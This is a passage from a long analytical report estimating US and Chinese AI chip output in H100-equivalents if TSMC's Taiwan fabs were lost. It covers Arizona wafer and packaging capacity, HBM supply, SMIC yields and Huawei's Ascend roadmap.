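The corrections nearly cancel out. A fab that started 20,000 wafers a month, all for Blackwell, would produce 13 million H100-equivalents a year by the quick estimate and 12.4 million by the corrected one. The estimate depends most on yield. A wafer gives about 37 H100-equivalents at 50% yield and about 63 at 85%.

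Actual production in 2025 implies fewer H100-equivalents per wafer. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD spent $7 billion on logic wafers that year, enough to buy about 380,000 at $17,500 to $19,000 each. The world's stock grew by some 12 to 15 million H100-equivalents over the same period, mostly from these four companies. That is 30 to 38 per wafer. Much of the difference has causes unrelated to how much computing power a wafer can provide, such as chips still in warehouses at the end of the year and the deliberately slow H20. Still, a cautious estimate might use 40 rather than 52.

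### Arizona's real capacity

TSMC says only that the Arizona site will produce tens of thousands of wafers a month. Industrial Info, a market research firm, puts the first fab at 10,000 to 30,000. The upper end matches the design capacity given in AnandTech's *TSMC Unveils Major U.S. Fab Expansion Plans* (2022). TrendForce (2025) reports that Intel's new fab nearby can handle about twice as many wafers as TSMC's first fab. Intel's fab has a capacity of around 40,000 a month, which implies about 20,000 for TSMC's.

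TSMC has also been expanding the fab's capacity, by a factor of 1.8 in 2026 alone. If that growth brings capacity to the planned 30,000 by the end of the year, the fab started the year at about 17,000. So 20,000 is a fair guess for the whole fab, though it may be a little low by now.

That figure is too high for AI chips alone, because Apple already uses part of the Arizona fab's capacity. GeekRadar reports that the fab is making more than 100 million chips for Apple products in 2026. Apple's chips vary in size, but if they average between 50 and 100 square millimetres, 100 million of them would take roughly 7,000 to 15,000 wafers a month. AMD also plans to make server processors in Arizona. That probably leaves about 10,000 wafers a month for AI chips, enough for 6.2 million H100-equivalents a year.

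After a loss, how much of the rest of the fab's capacity AI companies could take over would depend partly on politics. They could try to outbid Apple, but CNAS reports that TSMC has been reserving capacity for long-standing customers such as Apple, even at lower prices, because it fears that demand for AI might collapse. The US government could order the fab to prioritize AI chips, but makers of phones and ordinary servers would also be severely short of processors.

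| AI wafers started per month | H100-equivalents per year, if packaged |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3.1 million |
| 10,000 | 6.2 million |
| 20,000 | 12.5 million |
| 30,000 | 18.7 million |
| 40,000 | 25 million |

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD together used only about 32,000 logic wafers a month in 2025, so one Arizona fab working entirely on AI could have made well over half their dies. If American supply did fall to nothing without Taiwan, Arizona's size would not be the reason.

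### The packaging gap

The better reason is packaging. TSMC sends every wafer it makes in Arizona to Taiwan because all its CoWoS packaging lines are there, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*. The dies spend one to four weeks in testing and cutting, then about eight more weeks in packaging, assembly and final tests. If Arizona sends 10,000 AI wafers a month, a blockade at any time would trap unfinished American-made dies in Taiwan equivalent to over a million H100s.

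Several companies are building packaging plants in the United States:

- Amkor, an American packaging company, expects to finish its first factory in Peoria, Arizona, in mid-2027 and start production in early 2028. TSMC signed a ten-year agreement in June 2026 to buy packaging from Amkor, and in July Nvidia agreed to pay in advance for some of the expansion as part of a $1.5 billion deal, as Chip Scale Review (2026) reported.
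- TSMC started early work on its own Arizona packaging plant in 2026 and plans to have CoWoS running there before 2029.
- Intel already packages its own advanced chips in New Mexico. Google has reportedly booked it to package more than 3 million TPUs in 2028. If those are worth about 2.5 H100s each, like the TPUs that Broadcom shipped in late 2026, the order comes to 7.5 million H100-equivalents.

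The Intel order is the most interesting of these because Intel already has the lines, staff and experience. It would not help Nvidia immediately, since Intel's packaging method differs from CoWoS, so Nvidia would have to redesign the package, though not necessarily the dies inside it.

Arizona would need about 29,000 CoWoS wafers a month to package the dies from 20,000 logic wafers a month. This estimate uses the 2025 ratio of roughly one and a half CoWoS wafers per logic wafer. Epoch AI's figures imply that the four American designers used about 560,000 CoWoS wafers that year to package the dies from 380,000 logic wafers. At the end of 2023, TSMC's entire CoWoS capacity was about half of what Arizona would need. It grew to about 70,000 wafers a month in two years, so packaging can expand much faster than wafer production. But TSMC did this in Taiwan, at sites it already ran and with engineers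 who knew the process.

The United States could partly avoid the problem by making Nvidia chips that don't need CoWoS, such as the RTX Pro 6000, as I-Connect007 points out. This card uses ordinary graphics memory instead of HBM, and Arizona's node could make its processor. By Nvidia's advertised speeds, it does about half as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100, from a die almost as big. A wafer of them would give perhaps 23 H100-equivalents instead of 52. The cards would train large models poorly because their memory and the links between them are slow, but they could still run many smaller models. In an emergency, Arizona would probably make these chips first, and 10,000 wafers a month would give about 2.8 million H100-equivalents a year.

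### Memory

The United States makes no HBM domestically. Micron, the only American maker, produces its HBM in Taiwan and Japan. A war over Taiwan would therefore cut off some of the HBM supply as well as the processors.

The remaining supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), mostly Korean, would probably be enough at first, because processors would be scarcer than memory after the loss of TSMC. The four American designers bought about 90% of the world's HBM in 2025. Korean supply would limit production only if a war also disrupted Korean factories or shipping, or once American packaging capacity had grown substantially. HBM is light and valuable enough to transport by air if sea routes are disrupted.

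SK Hynix is building a plant in West Lafayette, Indiana, which should begin mass production of packaged HBM in the second half of 2028. Tom's Hardware concludes that the first AI chips to be made, packaged and fitted with American-packaged memory entirely in the United States will arrive around 2028 to 2029.

### Parts and engineers from Taiwan

TSMC's Arizona fab is in the United States, but the company that runs it is Taiwanese. Of TSMC's more than 83,000 employees, 87% work in Taiwan, according to SemiAnalysis. TSMC Arizona employs a little over 3,500. The company's main research center is in Hsinchu, and it develops each new node in Taiwan before transferring it abroad.

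TSMC also runs its big fabs through a shared control system with common recipes, tool settings and quality data, which Tom's Hardware describes as making several fabs work like one. Normally, this lets an improvement found in Tainan reach other fabs quickly. After a war, the Arizona fabs might lose contact with most of the people who understand their processes best. The first fab has been running for two years, and its staff could presumably keep a mature 4-nanometre line going. Starting 3-nanometre production at the second fab without help from Taiwan would be much harder. A fab also loses output if nobody can work out why its yield has dropped.

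Some Taiwanese engineers would already be in Arizona, and others might be able to leave Taiwan. The number of engineers could affect output more than the number of fab buildings. Nobody seems to have a good estimate of how long the Arizona fab could run at full yield without contact with Taiwan, so a estimate of US production could include a separate discount for this risk. Reducing Arizona's output by 10 to 30% in the first year seems reasonable, but that range is a guess.

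Materials are another weak point. Leading chips are mounted on ABF substrates, which carry signals between the package and the circuit board, and most of these substrates come from Japan and Taiwan. Servers also need many less prominent parts from Taiwan. Under a trade deal signed in early 2026, Taiwanese companies are to invest $250 billion in the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). That investment should eventually bring more of these suppliers to the United States.

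### Intel and Samsung

Only Intel and Samsung could replace TSMC's leading-edge wafers within a few years. Intel has the larger presence in the United States. Its Fab 52 in Arizona can start more than 10,000 wafers a week on 18A, a node that Intel places in the 2-nanometre class. Intel expects yields to reach industry-standard levels in early 2027. By stated capacity and node, Fab 52 is larger and more advanced than any factory TSMC is running in the country.

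But Intel has little experience making other companies' chips. Its foundry business took in $17.8 billion in 2025, of which outside customers paid only $307 million, mainly for packaging. Intel also uses Fab 52 to make its own processors for PCs and servers. AI servers need such processors too, so the United States would not want to convert the whole fab to AI chips.

Samsung does most of its advanced manufacturing in South Korea, but it is also building a 2-nanometre fab in Taylor, Texas. In July 2025 Tesla agreed to buy $16.5 billion worth of chips from Samsung, including the AI6 processor, which Samsung is to make in Taylor. The deal shows that a large customer will trust Samsung with an important AI chip. But the AI6 is for Tesla's own cars, robots and computers, and Tesla designed it for Samsung from the start.

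Together, the foundries other than TSMC have more capacity than their reputation suggests. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC had about 90% of the world's capacity at 5 nanometres and below in 2025, which leaves around 32,000 wafers a month for everyone else. This is about as many as all four American AI chip designers combined used that year. The estimate is very sensitive to TSMC's share, falling from 51,000 wafers a month if the share was 85% to 15,000 if it was 95%. Even 15,000 wafers a month could supply a great many AI chips if the chips had been designed for those fabs.

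### How long it takes to move a design

A chip designer can't send the same files to a different foundry, because a chip's layout depends on the exact transistors, wiring rules and ready-made circuit blocks that the foundry offers. To move from TSMC to Intel, Nvidia could keep the logical design of its processor but would have to redo the physical layout, find or develop new blocks for functions such as the memory connection, and check everything again. It would then order new masks and wait several months for the first wafers and packaged samples. If the samples had a serious fault, as first samples often do, Nvidia would have to repeat part of the process.

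A company that decided to switch foundries would probably need two to three years to reach volume production. With an unlimited budget and government help, it might take 18 months, especially for a simpler chip. A company that had already begun work with Intel or Samsung could be quicker still, so producing test designs at a second foundry is a cheap precaution.

Moving a chip design between TSMC fabs is easier than moving it to another company's fab because TSMC's fabs use the same processes and tools, but each customer still has to qualify its product on the new line. TSMC's Arizona fab produced its first Nvidia Blackwell wafer in October 2025, about a year after it began volume production.

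New factories take longer than new designs. CNAS estimates that a fab takes two to four years to build, and sometimes more. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that developing a technology such as A14, building the capacity and ramping it up now takes five to seven years, and that there are "no shortcuts". That figure includes the research, so it overstates the time needed to add capacity at an existing node.

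Losing TSMC would also free up machines meant for the fabs it is building in Taiwan, which could go to Arizona, Texas or Korea instead. Machines might then be easier to get than they are now, and shortages of clean rooms and of people who know how to run the machines would limit production.

### What survives in each case

In a short blockade, TSMC's Arizona site could keep making dies, but nobody could package them. If it started 15,000 AI wafers a month and the stoppage lasted seven months, it would stockpile enough dies for about 5.5 million H100-equivalents, which could be packaged after the stoppage ended. TSMC's packaging lines should be able to handle about 100,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. If a tenth of that capacity were spare, clearing the stockpile would take over a year.

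If Taiwan's fabs are out for years but Arizona keeps running, the American inflow of chips depends on how quickly packaging plants open. The table assumes that Taiwan's fabs stop at the start of 2027, that AI companies get some of the wafers that would have gone to other customers, and that the second Arizona fab opens roughly on time and adds about 20,000 wafers a month by 2029. The packaged shares are guesses based on the announced plants, assuming a serious effort to speed them up.

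| Year | AI wafers per month | Share packaged | H100-equivalents added | Unpackaged dies in store, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 15,000 | 0% | 0 | 9.4 million |
| 2028 | 20,000 | 25% | 3.1 million | 18.7 million |
| 2029 | 30,000 | 60% | 11.2 million | 26.2 million |

The starting stocks imply that the United States added about 22 million H100-equivalents in 2026. On these assumptions, it would add almost nothing in the first year, then about a seventh of the 2026 amount, then half. Making cards that don't need CoWoS would reduce the first year's shortfall, but it would use up wafers that could have become better chips later. How many to make would depend on how soon the packaging plants were due.

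The last column gives a reason to spend on packaging first. By the end of 2028, the stored dies would provide about half as much computing power as the United States now owns, once packaged, and each new packaging line could start packaging them immediately. If the government and the chip companies could add enough packaging capacity a year sooner, they would gain more computing power than a new fab could provide in the same time.

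If all TSMC production stops, including in Arizona, the United States will have to wait for Intel and Samsung. The first chips redesigned for their processes would arrive in volume in about 2029. If half of Intel's Fab 52 were making AI chips by then, with the same computing power per wafer as Blackwell, it would produce up to 12 million H100-equivalents a year. Intel's yields on very large dies are unproven, so 6 million is a safer estimate. Until American packaging plants open in 2028, the United States would be in nearly the same position as if TSMC's Arizona fabs had survived, except that it would have no stockpile of dies to draw on.

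If China captures Taiwan's fabs, the Arizona plants would still be on American soil, and Washington would surely not let a Chinese-controlled company run them or shut them down. American output would therefore be similar to what it would be if only Taiwan's fabs were lost. Any chips that China chose to export would be in addition to that output.

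## What China can produce on its own

China's AI chip factories would keep running if TSMC stopped, at least while their imported tools and materials lasted. In 2026 they are on course to make chips equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s, a twentieth of what the United States is adding. About a third of that output uses foreign memory that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled, and the stockpile is nearly gone. Future growth depends mainly on SMIC, which makes the processor dies, and CXMT, a memory maker that only recently began producing HBM in quantity.

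### Seven nanometres without EUV

SMIC can't buy EUV machines, so it uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. DUV light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres, compared with 13.5 for EUV, so a single exposure can't print lines as fine as a 7-nanometre process needs. SMIC therefore uses multipatterning. It splits the pattern for one layer into several coarser patterns, then prints and etches them in turn so that the lines of each fall between the lines of the others. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) write that ASML's NXT:1980 machines, which the company could still sell to China in 2025, are good enough for this. They think the same machines could make chips more advanced than 7 nanometres if someone subsidized the slow output and poor yields.

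Every extra pass takes machine time and adds a chance of misalignment. JPMorgan estimates that SMIC and its partners need about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Huawei processor, while TSMC needs about three for a similar node (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, 2026). A wafer that SMIC starts in June won't become a chip until the following year, so most of the capacity it added in 2026 won't increase chip sales until 2027.

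SMIC's chips are also less dense than TSMC's. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, while TSMC's N3P, which Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips, fits about 224 million. Published densities depend on which kinds of circuit an analyst counts, which is probably why Yadav and Reason give a much higher figure, 315 million, for TSMC's 3-nanometre node. SMIC's next process, N+4, should be only about 20% denser than N+3. A teardown of a Huawei phone processor made on N+3 found progress on density but still a significant gap in energy efficiency, as Lee reports in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (2026).

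SMIC doesn't publish its yields, but simple arithmetic shows why they matter so much for AI chips. If defects fall at random on a wafer, the share of dies without any is

e^(−DA)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI takes as an example a phone processor of 137 square millimetres with a yield of 70%. That implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At the same defect rate, only 35% of dies measuring 400 square millimetres would work, 18% at 665 and 12% at 800.

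Huawei seems to have designed its newest chip, the Ascend 950, around this problem. It has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, while the Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, has two of about 665. At the defect rate above, a wafer would yield about 48 good dies of the smaller size or 14 of the larger.

### How many wafers SMIC can make

Estimates of SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below differ by a factor of about three.

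| Source | What it covers | Wafers per month |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 7 nm and below, end of 2025 | 45,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | 7 nm and below, 2026 | 60,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | 7 nm and below, 2027 | 80,000 |
| Tom's Hardware | 22 nm and below, 2026 | 50,000–60,000 or more |
| Tom's Hardware | 7 nm and 5 nm, target after a two-year expansion | 100,000 |

Patel and colleagues call their figures conservative, but they are hard to reconcile with the other estimates. If everything from 22 nanometres down comes to 50,000 or 60,000 wafers a month, SMIC can't be making 60,000 at 7 nanometres alone. Tom's Hardware also describes the target of 100,000 as a fivefold increase, which implies a starting point of about 20,000. A range of 20,000 to 60,000 a month for 2026 seems fair. SMIC also hopes to reach half a million by 2030, but a central estimate shouldn't include that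 goal.

SMIC's financial results don't show how many AI processors it can make. Its fabs ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, and it told customers to expect higher prices, according to James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. But that figure covers all its processes, most of them much older than 7 nanometres. Revenue rose again to a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter. In *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (2026), Ma reports for the state-run Global Times that SMIC's co-chief executive attributed the rise to AI-related power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers, none of which are AI processors.

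Huawei is also building its own fabs. According to Patel and colleagues, it spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. It also set up a toolmaker, SiCarrier, to copy foreign machines. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues cited reports that Huawei's fabs might together outproduce SMIC by 2026. In 2026 Tom's Hardware described two dedicated Huawei plants as still under way, with unclear ownership, and said they could exceed SMIC's comparable lines once fully operational. Estimates of China's output should probably exclude these fabs until 2027 at the earliest, and anyone adding them to a forecast for "China" should check that it hasn't already counted them under SMIC.

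### Huawei's chips

Huawei sells about half of the AI chips that Chinese companies design. Its roadmap looks like this:

| Chip | Launch | H100-equivalents | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | Main chip of 2025 | 0.76 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s |
| Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | 0.5 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 0.5 | 96 or 144 GB | 4 TB/s |
| Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | About 1 | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s |
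| Ascend 970 | 2028 | About 2 | Not known | 14.4 TB/s |

The 950 counts for less than the older 910C because its dies are much smaller. The two versions of the 950 use the same processor dies but suit different work. The 950PR is for processing prompts, which takes a lot of arithmetic. The 950DT is for training models and generating answers, which take much more memory bandwidth.

When Huawei announced its Ascend 950, 960 and 970 chips in September 2025, it planned the 960 for the end of 2027. It has since moved the 960DT forward to the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR to the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The earlier launches may not add much to Chinese computing power. The 960DT does about twice as much arithmetic as the 950DT, but ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) gives its memory as 288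 gigabytes, which is two or three times as much. If memory limits production, Huawei will get no more computing power out of each gigabyte than before.

Huawei makes up for weak chips partly by joining more of them together. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 chips, where Nvidia's standard system links 72, but it draws nearly four times as much power. Huawei planned to connect 15,488 chips in its next large system, the Atlas 960, but then cut the number to 4,096. Software is another weakness. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips with Huawei engineers on site and had to go back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. DeepSeek has since tuned its V4 model to run on Ascend, and demand for the chips has soared. But running a finished model is easier than training one, so measuring Huawei's chips in H100-equivalents probably still overstates what they can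 do.

### The die bank

Many of the Ascend chips sold so far contain processor dies made by TSMC. In 2024 Huawei bought about $500 million worth of 7-nanometre wafers from TSMC through Sophgo, a Chinese firm that Epoch AI calls a shell company. TSMC would not have been allowed to sell them to Huawei directly. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies this way, a stockpile that analysts call the die bank.

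The two figures are reasonably consistent. If a wafer cost about $10,000, Huawei got some 50,000 of them, each with room for about 77 dies of the 910C's size. To produce 2.9 million good dies, TSMC would have needed a yield of about 75%, which is believable for a process it had been running for six years.

Huawei used the dies quickly. The Ascend 910B uses one die, and its successor, the 910C, uses two. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. Those chips contain about 2 million dies, and the 430,000 more 910Cs that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would bring the total to 2.8 million dies. If packaging ruins a fifth of the chips, as Epoch AI assumes, Huawei would have used about 3.5 million dies, which is more than the whole stockpile, so SMIC must have supplied the rest.

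Patel and colleagues expected the die bank to run out by about the middle of 2026, and Epoch AI models it as fully used by the end of that year. Huawei's stockpile of foreign HBM also suggests that the dies will run out. Most of that memory is an older type that fits the 910C but not the 950DT, so Huawei's best use for what remains is to build the last 910Cs, which would also use up the remaining dies.

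Patel and colleagues believed that SMIC would make more dies in 2025 than Huawei had memory for, so some may be left over, but nobody outside Huawei has counted them. Even 500,000 leftover dies would make only 250,000 chips, equivalent to 190,000 H100s, or about 4% of China's estimated stock. Those chips would also need 2 million stacks of HBM, which Huawei doesn't have.

The argument that China could rely on stockpiled TSMC-made dies after losing access to TSMC is out of date, though it was reasonable in early 2025. If the loss comes in 2027 or later, those dies will already be in working chips, which are included in the starting stock of 5 million H100-equivalents. Adding the dies separately would count them twice. Forecasts that extend Huawei's 2024-to-2025 growth into later years are also out of date, because much of that growth depended on TSMC's dies and Samsung's memory.

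### Epoch AI's model of Huawei's output

The most detailed public estimate of how many chips Huawei can make comes from a model that Epoch AI published in September 2026. The model assumes that memory limits production, estimates how much memory Huawei can get from each source, and calculates how many chips that would be enough for.

Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before the controls took effect, most of them from Samsung. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of these, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. By the end of 2025, Huawei had built 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight each. Those chips contain 6.1 million stacks, and packaging failures raise the total used to 7.6 million. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 350,000 more 910Cs, of which 280,000 would survive packaging. Memory smuggled in 2025 was enough for another 150,000 chips.

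| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Chinese memory other than HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled HBM, stretched by smuggling in 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Epoch AI expects a total of 1.5 million Huawei chips, with the computing power of 880,000 H100s. The last column adds up to slightly less because it uses the rounded values above. Nvidia should ship 5.9 million chips in the same year, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would therefore be less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power, or 6% at the most favorable end of the range. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei itself expected to ship 1.5 million chips.

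Only 14% of Huawei's computing power in 2026 comes from chips with Chinese HBM. Epoch AI projects that production of these chips will increase about eightfold by 2028, to about 1 million H100-equivalents a year, or roughly 1% of what Nvidia would then make. This projection is not directly comparable to Huawei's 2026 total of 880,000, which also includes chips with stockpiled or smuggled memory and chips without HBM.

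Huawei compares somewhat better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth. If it used only Chinese HBM, it would ship 1.4% as much bandwidth as Nvidia in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028.

The smuggling figures are the weakest part. Epoch AI derived them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two distributors of Samsung memory that analysts suspect of supplying China, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte. It calls the result speculative. A unit of HBM3E, a recent type of HBM, cost several hundred dollars in China in late 2025 and about $4,000 a year later, according to a broker quoted in Stan's *HBM smuggling* (2026). If a unit is a 24-gigabyte stack, that is about $170 per gigabyte. The distributors may charge far less than a Shenzhen broker does, but if their prices also rose, the same revenue now corresponds to much less memory, and the estimate of 80,000 chips using smuggled memory may be too high.

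### Other Chinese designers

Several Chinese companies besides Huawei make AI chips. Chinese companies shipped 1.65 million AI chips in 2025, according to the market research firm IDC. Huawei shipped 812,000 of them, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head 265,000, and Baidu's Kunlunxin and the chip designer Cambricon about 116,000 each. Nvidia still sold 2.2 million chips in China that year.

Huawei thus made about half of the chips, but Epoch AI estimates that it accounted for about 80% of the computing power that Chinese designers produced, so the other designers' chips must be much weaker on average. If Huawei's share is also 80% in 2026, its 880,000 H100-equivalents imply a total of 1.1 million for all Chinese designers.

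The smaller firms are growing, though. Iluvatar CoreX has doubled its shipments to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to 100,000 chips in 2026, according to Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). In May, MetaX began mass-producing its C600 chip, which it says uses an entirely domestic manufacturing process, according to Ma's *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (2026). These companies also need HBM, and Epoch AI assumes that competition from them will reduce Huawei's share of CXMT's supply from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028. A chip Cambricon builds with HBM Huawei wanted adds little to the national total, so projecting each company separately and adding the results would overstate China's output.

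### Is memory or SMIC the tighter limit?

Patel and colleagues argued in 2025 that HBM was the bottleneck and that SMIC no longer was. As evidence, they noted that in trade talks Beijing asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM but did not ask for access to TSMC or for better lithography machines. Others think SMIC is the more immediate problem. In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) argue that SMIC's limited 7-nanometre capacity is a bigger obstacle to replacing Nvidia than chip design.

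A wafer calculation can test both views. A wafer fits about 137 whole Ascend 950 dies, by the formula used earlier for Blackwell. Each chip needs two working dies, 80% of chips survive packaging, and each chip counts as 0.5 H100-equivalents. In Epoch AI's model, Huawei makes 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026, counting both versions.

| Share of dies that work | Chips per wafer | H100-equivalents per wafer | Wafers per month for 1.07 million chips |
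|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11 | 5.5 | 8,100 |
| 35% | 19 | 9.6 | 4,600 |
| 60% | 33 | 16.4 | 2,700 |

Even at the worst yield, Huawei would need only 8,100 of the 20,000 to 60,000 wafers that SMIC can probably start each month. At a 35% yield, the 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM would take about 1,000 wafers. No plausible error in the yield estimate would change the conclusion that SMIC could make many times as many processor dies as China has HBM for, so Patel and colleagues are right about chips that use HBM.

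The table also shows that a wafer of Ascend 950s made by SMIC gives about 10 H100-equivalents, while a wafer of Blackwells gives about 52. China therefore needs more than five times as many wafers for the same computing power.

But SMIC has other customers. If Huawei wants 50 million phone processors a year and the yield is 70%, those alone would take about 13,500 wafers a month, three times as many as its AI chips. At the low end of the capacity estimates, phone processors and Ascends together would nearly fill SMIC's advanced lines, leaving fourteen other chipmakers to compete for the rest. Liang and Li's view makes sense for those chipmakers and for the 950PR, which Epoch AI thinks doesn't use HBM. (Huawei calls the 950PR's memory a type of HBM, but in a purported picture of the chip it sits too far from the processor to be HBM.) Tom's Hardware expected Huawei's target of 750,000 to fall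 short of demand. The price of a 950PR rose by about a third in 2026, faster than that of the 910C, which does use HBM, so a shortage of HBM can't be the whole explanation.

Huawei's comments fit either view. Eric Xu, a rotating chairman, admitted in September that the company could not produce enough to satisfy even its Chinese customers. Outside experts attributed the smaller Atlas 960 to limits on both chipmaking capacity and HBM.

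In an emergency, the government could order SMIC to make fewer phone chips and get more AI processors within about eight months. It couldn't increase the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) the same way, because the production lines CXMT would need don't exist yet.

Losing TSMC might loosen the memory limit, because Samsung and SK Hynix would have a lot of HBM and few legal buyers, while Huawei would have processors that lack memory. Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei gets from Chinese makers, so a leak of 1.4% of Nvidia's supply would double Huawei's. South Korea might well enforce the export rules more strictly during a war, and American firms might stockpile the surplus. If enforcement failed, SMIC's chip production would become the limit. At a 35% yield, 20,000 wafers a month would make at most 2.3 million H100-equivalents a year, and 60,000 would make at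 most 6.9 million, assuming no wafers were used for phones.

### How fast Chinese HBM can grow

HBM is harder to make than ordinary memory because manufacturers must run thousands of tiny vertical connections through each die and stack eight or more dies without ruining any. CXMT makes ordinary memory on a large scale. Patel and colleagues expected it to process 257,000 wafers a month in 2026, nearly 15% of the world total, but it had not yet installed the equipment to turn much of that output into HBM.

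Epoch AI's model uses later SemiAnalysis figures for the wafers that CXMT devotes to HBM. The year-end rates are 5,000 wafers a month in 2025, 30,000 in 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. A smaller company, XMC, adds about a tenth as much. Multiplying a year-end rate by twelve gives far too many chips for that year, because capacity grows during the year and a wafer takes about five months to become part of an Ascend. Accounting for both cuts the 2026 estimate by three quarters.

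Recent news about Chinese HBM is mixed. In September 2026 CXMT began mass production on its fifth-generation memory process, but the products it announced were for phones. *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Huawei will present a design for a custom HBM with twice as many data connections as the current standard at a conference in February 2027, but a conference paper doesn't show that Huawei can make millions of working stacks. Stan relays a report from The Information that Huawei has told some customers that the 960DT will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory and has asked some of them to find it themselves. This is probably the most telling evidence, because it suggests that Huawei doesn't expect to have enough Chinese HBM in 2027.

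The shortage has also made chips more expensive. Reuters reports that Huawei raised the price of a 950DT by 20 to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000). Epoch AI had assumed a price of $20,000. A 950DT now costs nearly as much as Nvidia's B300 (around $40,000) but does a fifth as much 8-bit arithmetic.

### Up to 2030 and beyond

On optimistic assumptions, China's AI chip output could grow very quickly at the end of the decade. Epoch AI supposes that Chinese memory makers process 2 million wafers a month by the end of 2030 and use 30% of them for HBM, which would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Epoch AI calls this scenario rough, and it depends on the Ascend 980, a chip whose specifications Huawei hasn't published.

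SMIC would no longer have much spare capacity. If N+4 gives 20% more computing power per wafer than N+3 and yield stays at about a third, producing 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents would take 87,000 to 130,000 wafers a month. At a 60% yield, it would take 51,000 to 76,000. SMIC would have to reach its target of 100,000 wafers a month and use most of them for Huawei's AI chips, or improve its yields a lot.

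If TSMC were lost, China's 12 to 18 million a year would be about as much as the United States could hope to produce itself in 2029. Epoch AI finds the result reassuring for the United States because even 18 million would be only 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028, but Nvidia would make those chips at TSMC.

Huawei plans to get past SMIC's density limit with a technique it calls LogicFolding, which stacks two layers of processor circuits and joins them with dense copper connections. Huawei reports that its first phone chip made this way has 54% more transistors per square millimetre of footprint, and either uses 41% less power or runs at a 13% higher clock speed. It aims to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031. The first Ascend AI chip to use the technique is due in 2030, about two years after Nvidia plans to stack much denser dies.

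Yield is again a problem. If 70% of small phone dies work, about half of all two-layer stacks will. With 400-square-millimetre dies, about 12% of stacks will work, and with the largest dies, about 1%. Huawei could avoid some of this loss by testing dies before joining them, but each stack would still use twice as much silicon as a single die. LogicFolding can make a chip faster and more efficient, but it does little to increase the computing power China gets from each wafer, so it wouldn't relieve a wafer shortage.

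Chinese EUV machines would help China make denser chips and more of them. Epoch AI judged in its September report that China's efforts to build its own advanced lithography machines probably won't succeed until after 2030, and that SMIC can't get beyond the equivalent of 5 nanometres before then. If that is right, the machines will come too late to matter if TSMC is lost this decade.

### A yearly estimate

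The table puts these pieces together, in millions of H100-equivalents. It assumes that China's supply of imported tools and materials continues.

| Source | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, with Chinese HBM | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Huawei, without HBM | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Huawei, with stockpiled or smuggled HBM | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Other Chinese designers | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | **1.1** | **1.3** | **2.3** |

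The figures for 2026 and the 1.0 for 2028 follow from Epoch AI's model. The 0.5 for Chinese HBM in 2027 is based on CXMT's planned wafer production, adjusted for the five-month delay. The other designers' output follows from their share of CXMT's HBM. The amounts for chips without HBM and for smuggling after 2026 are guesses.

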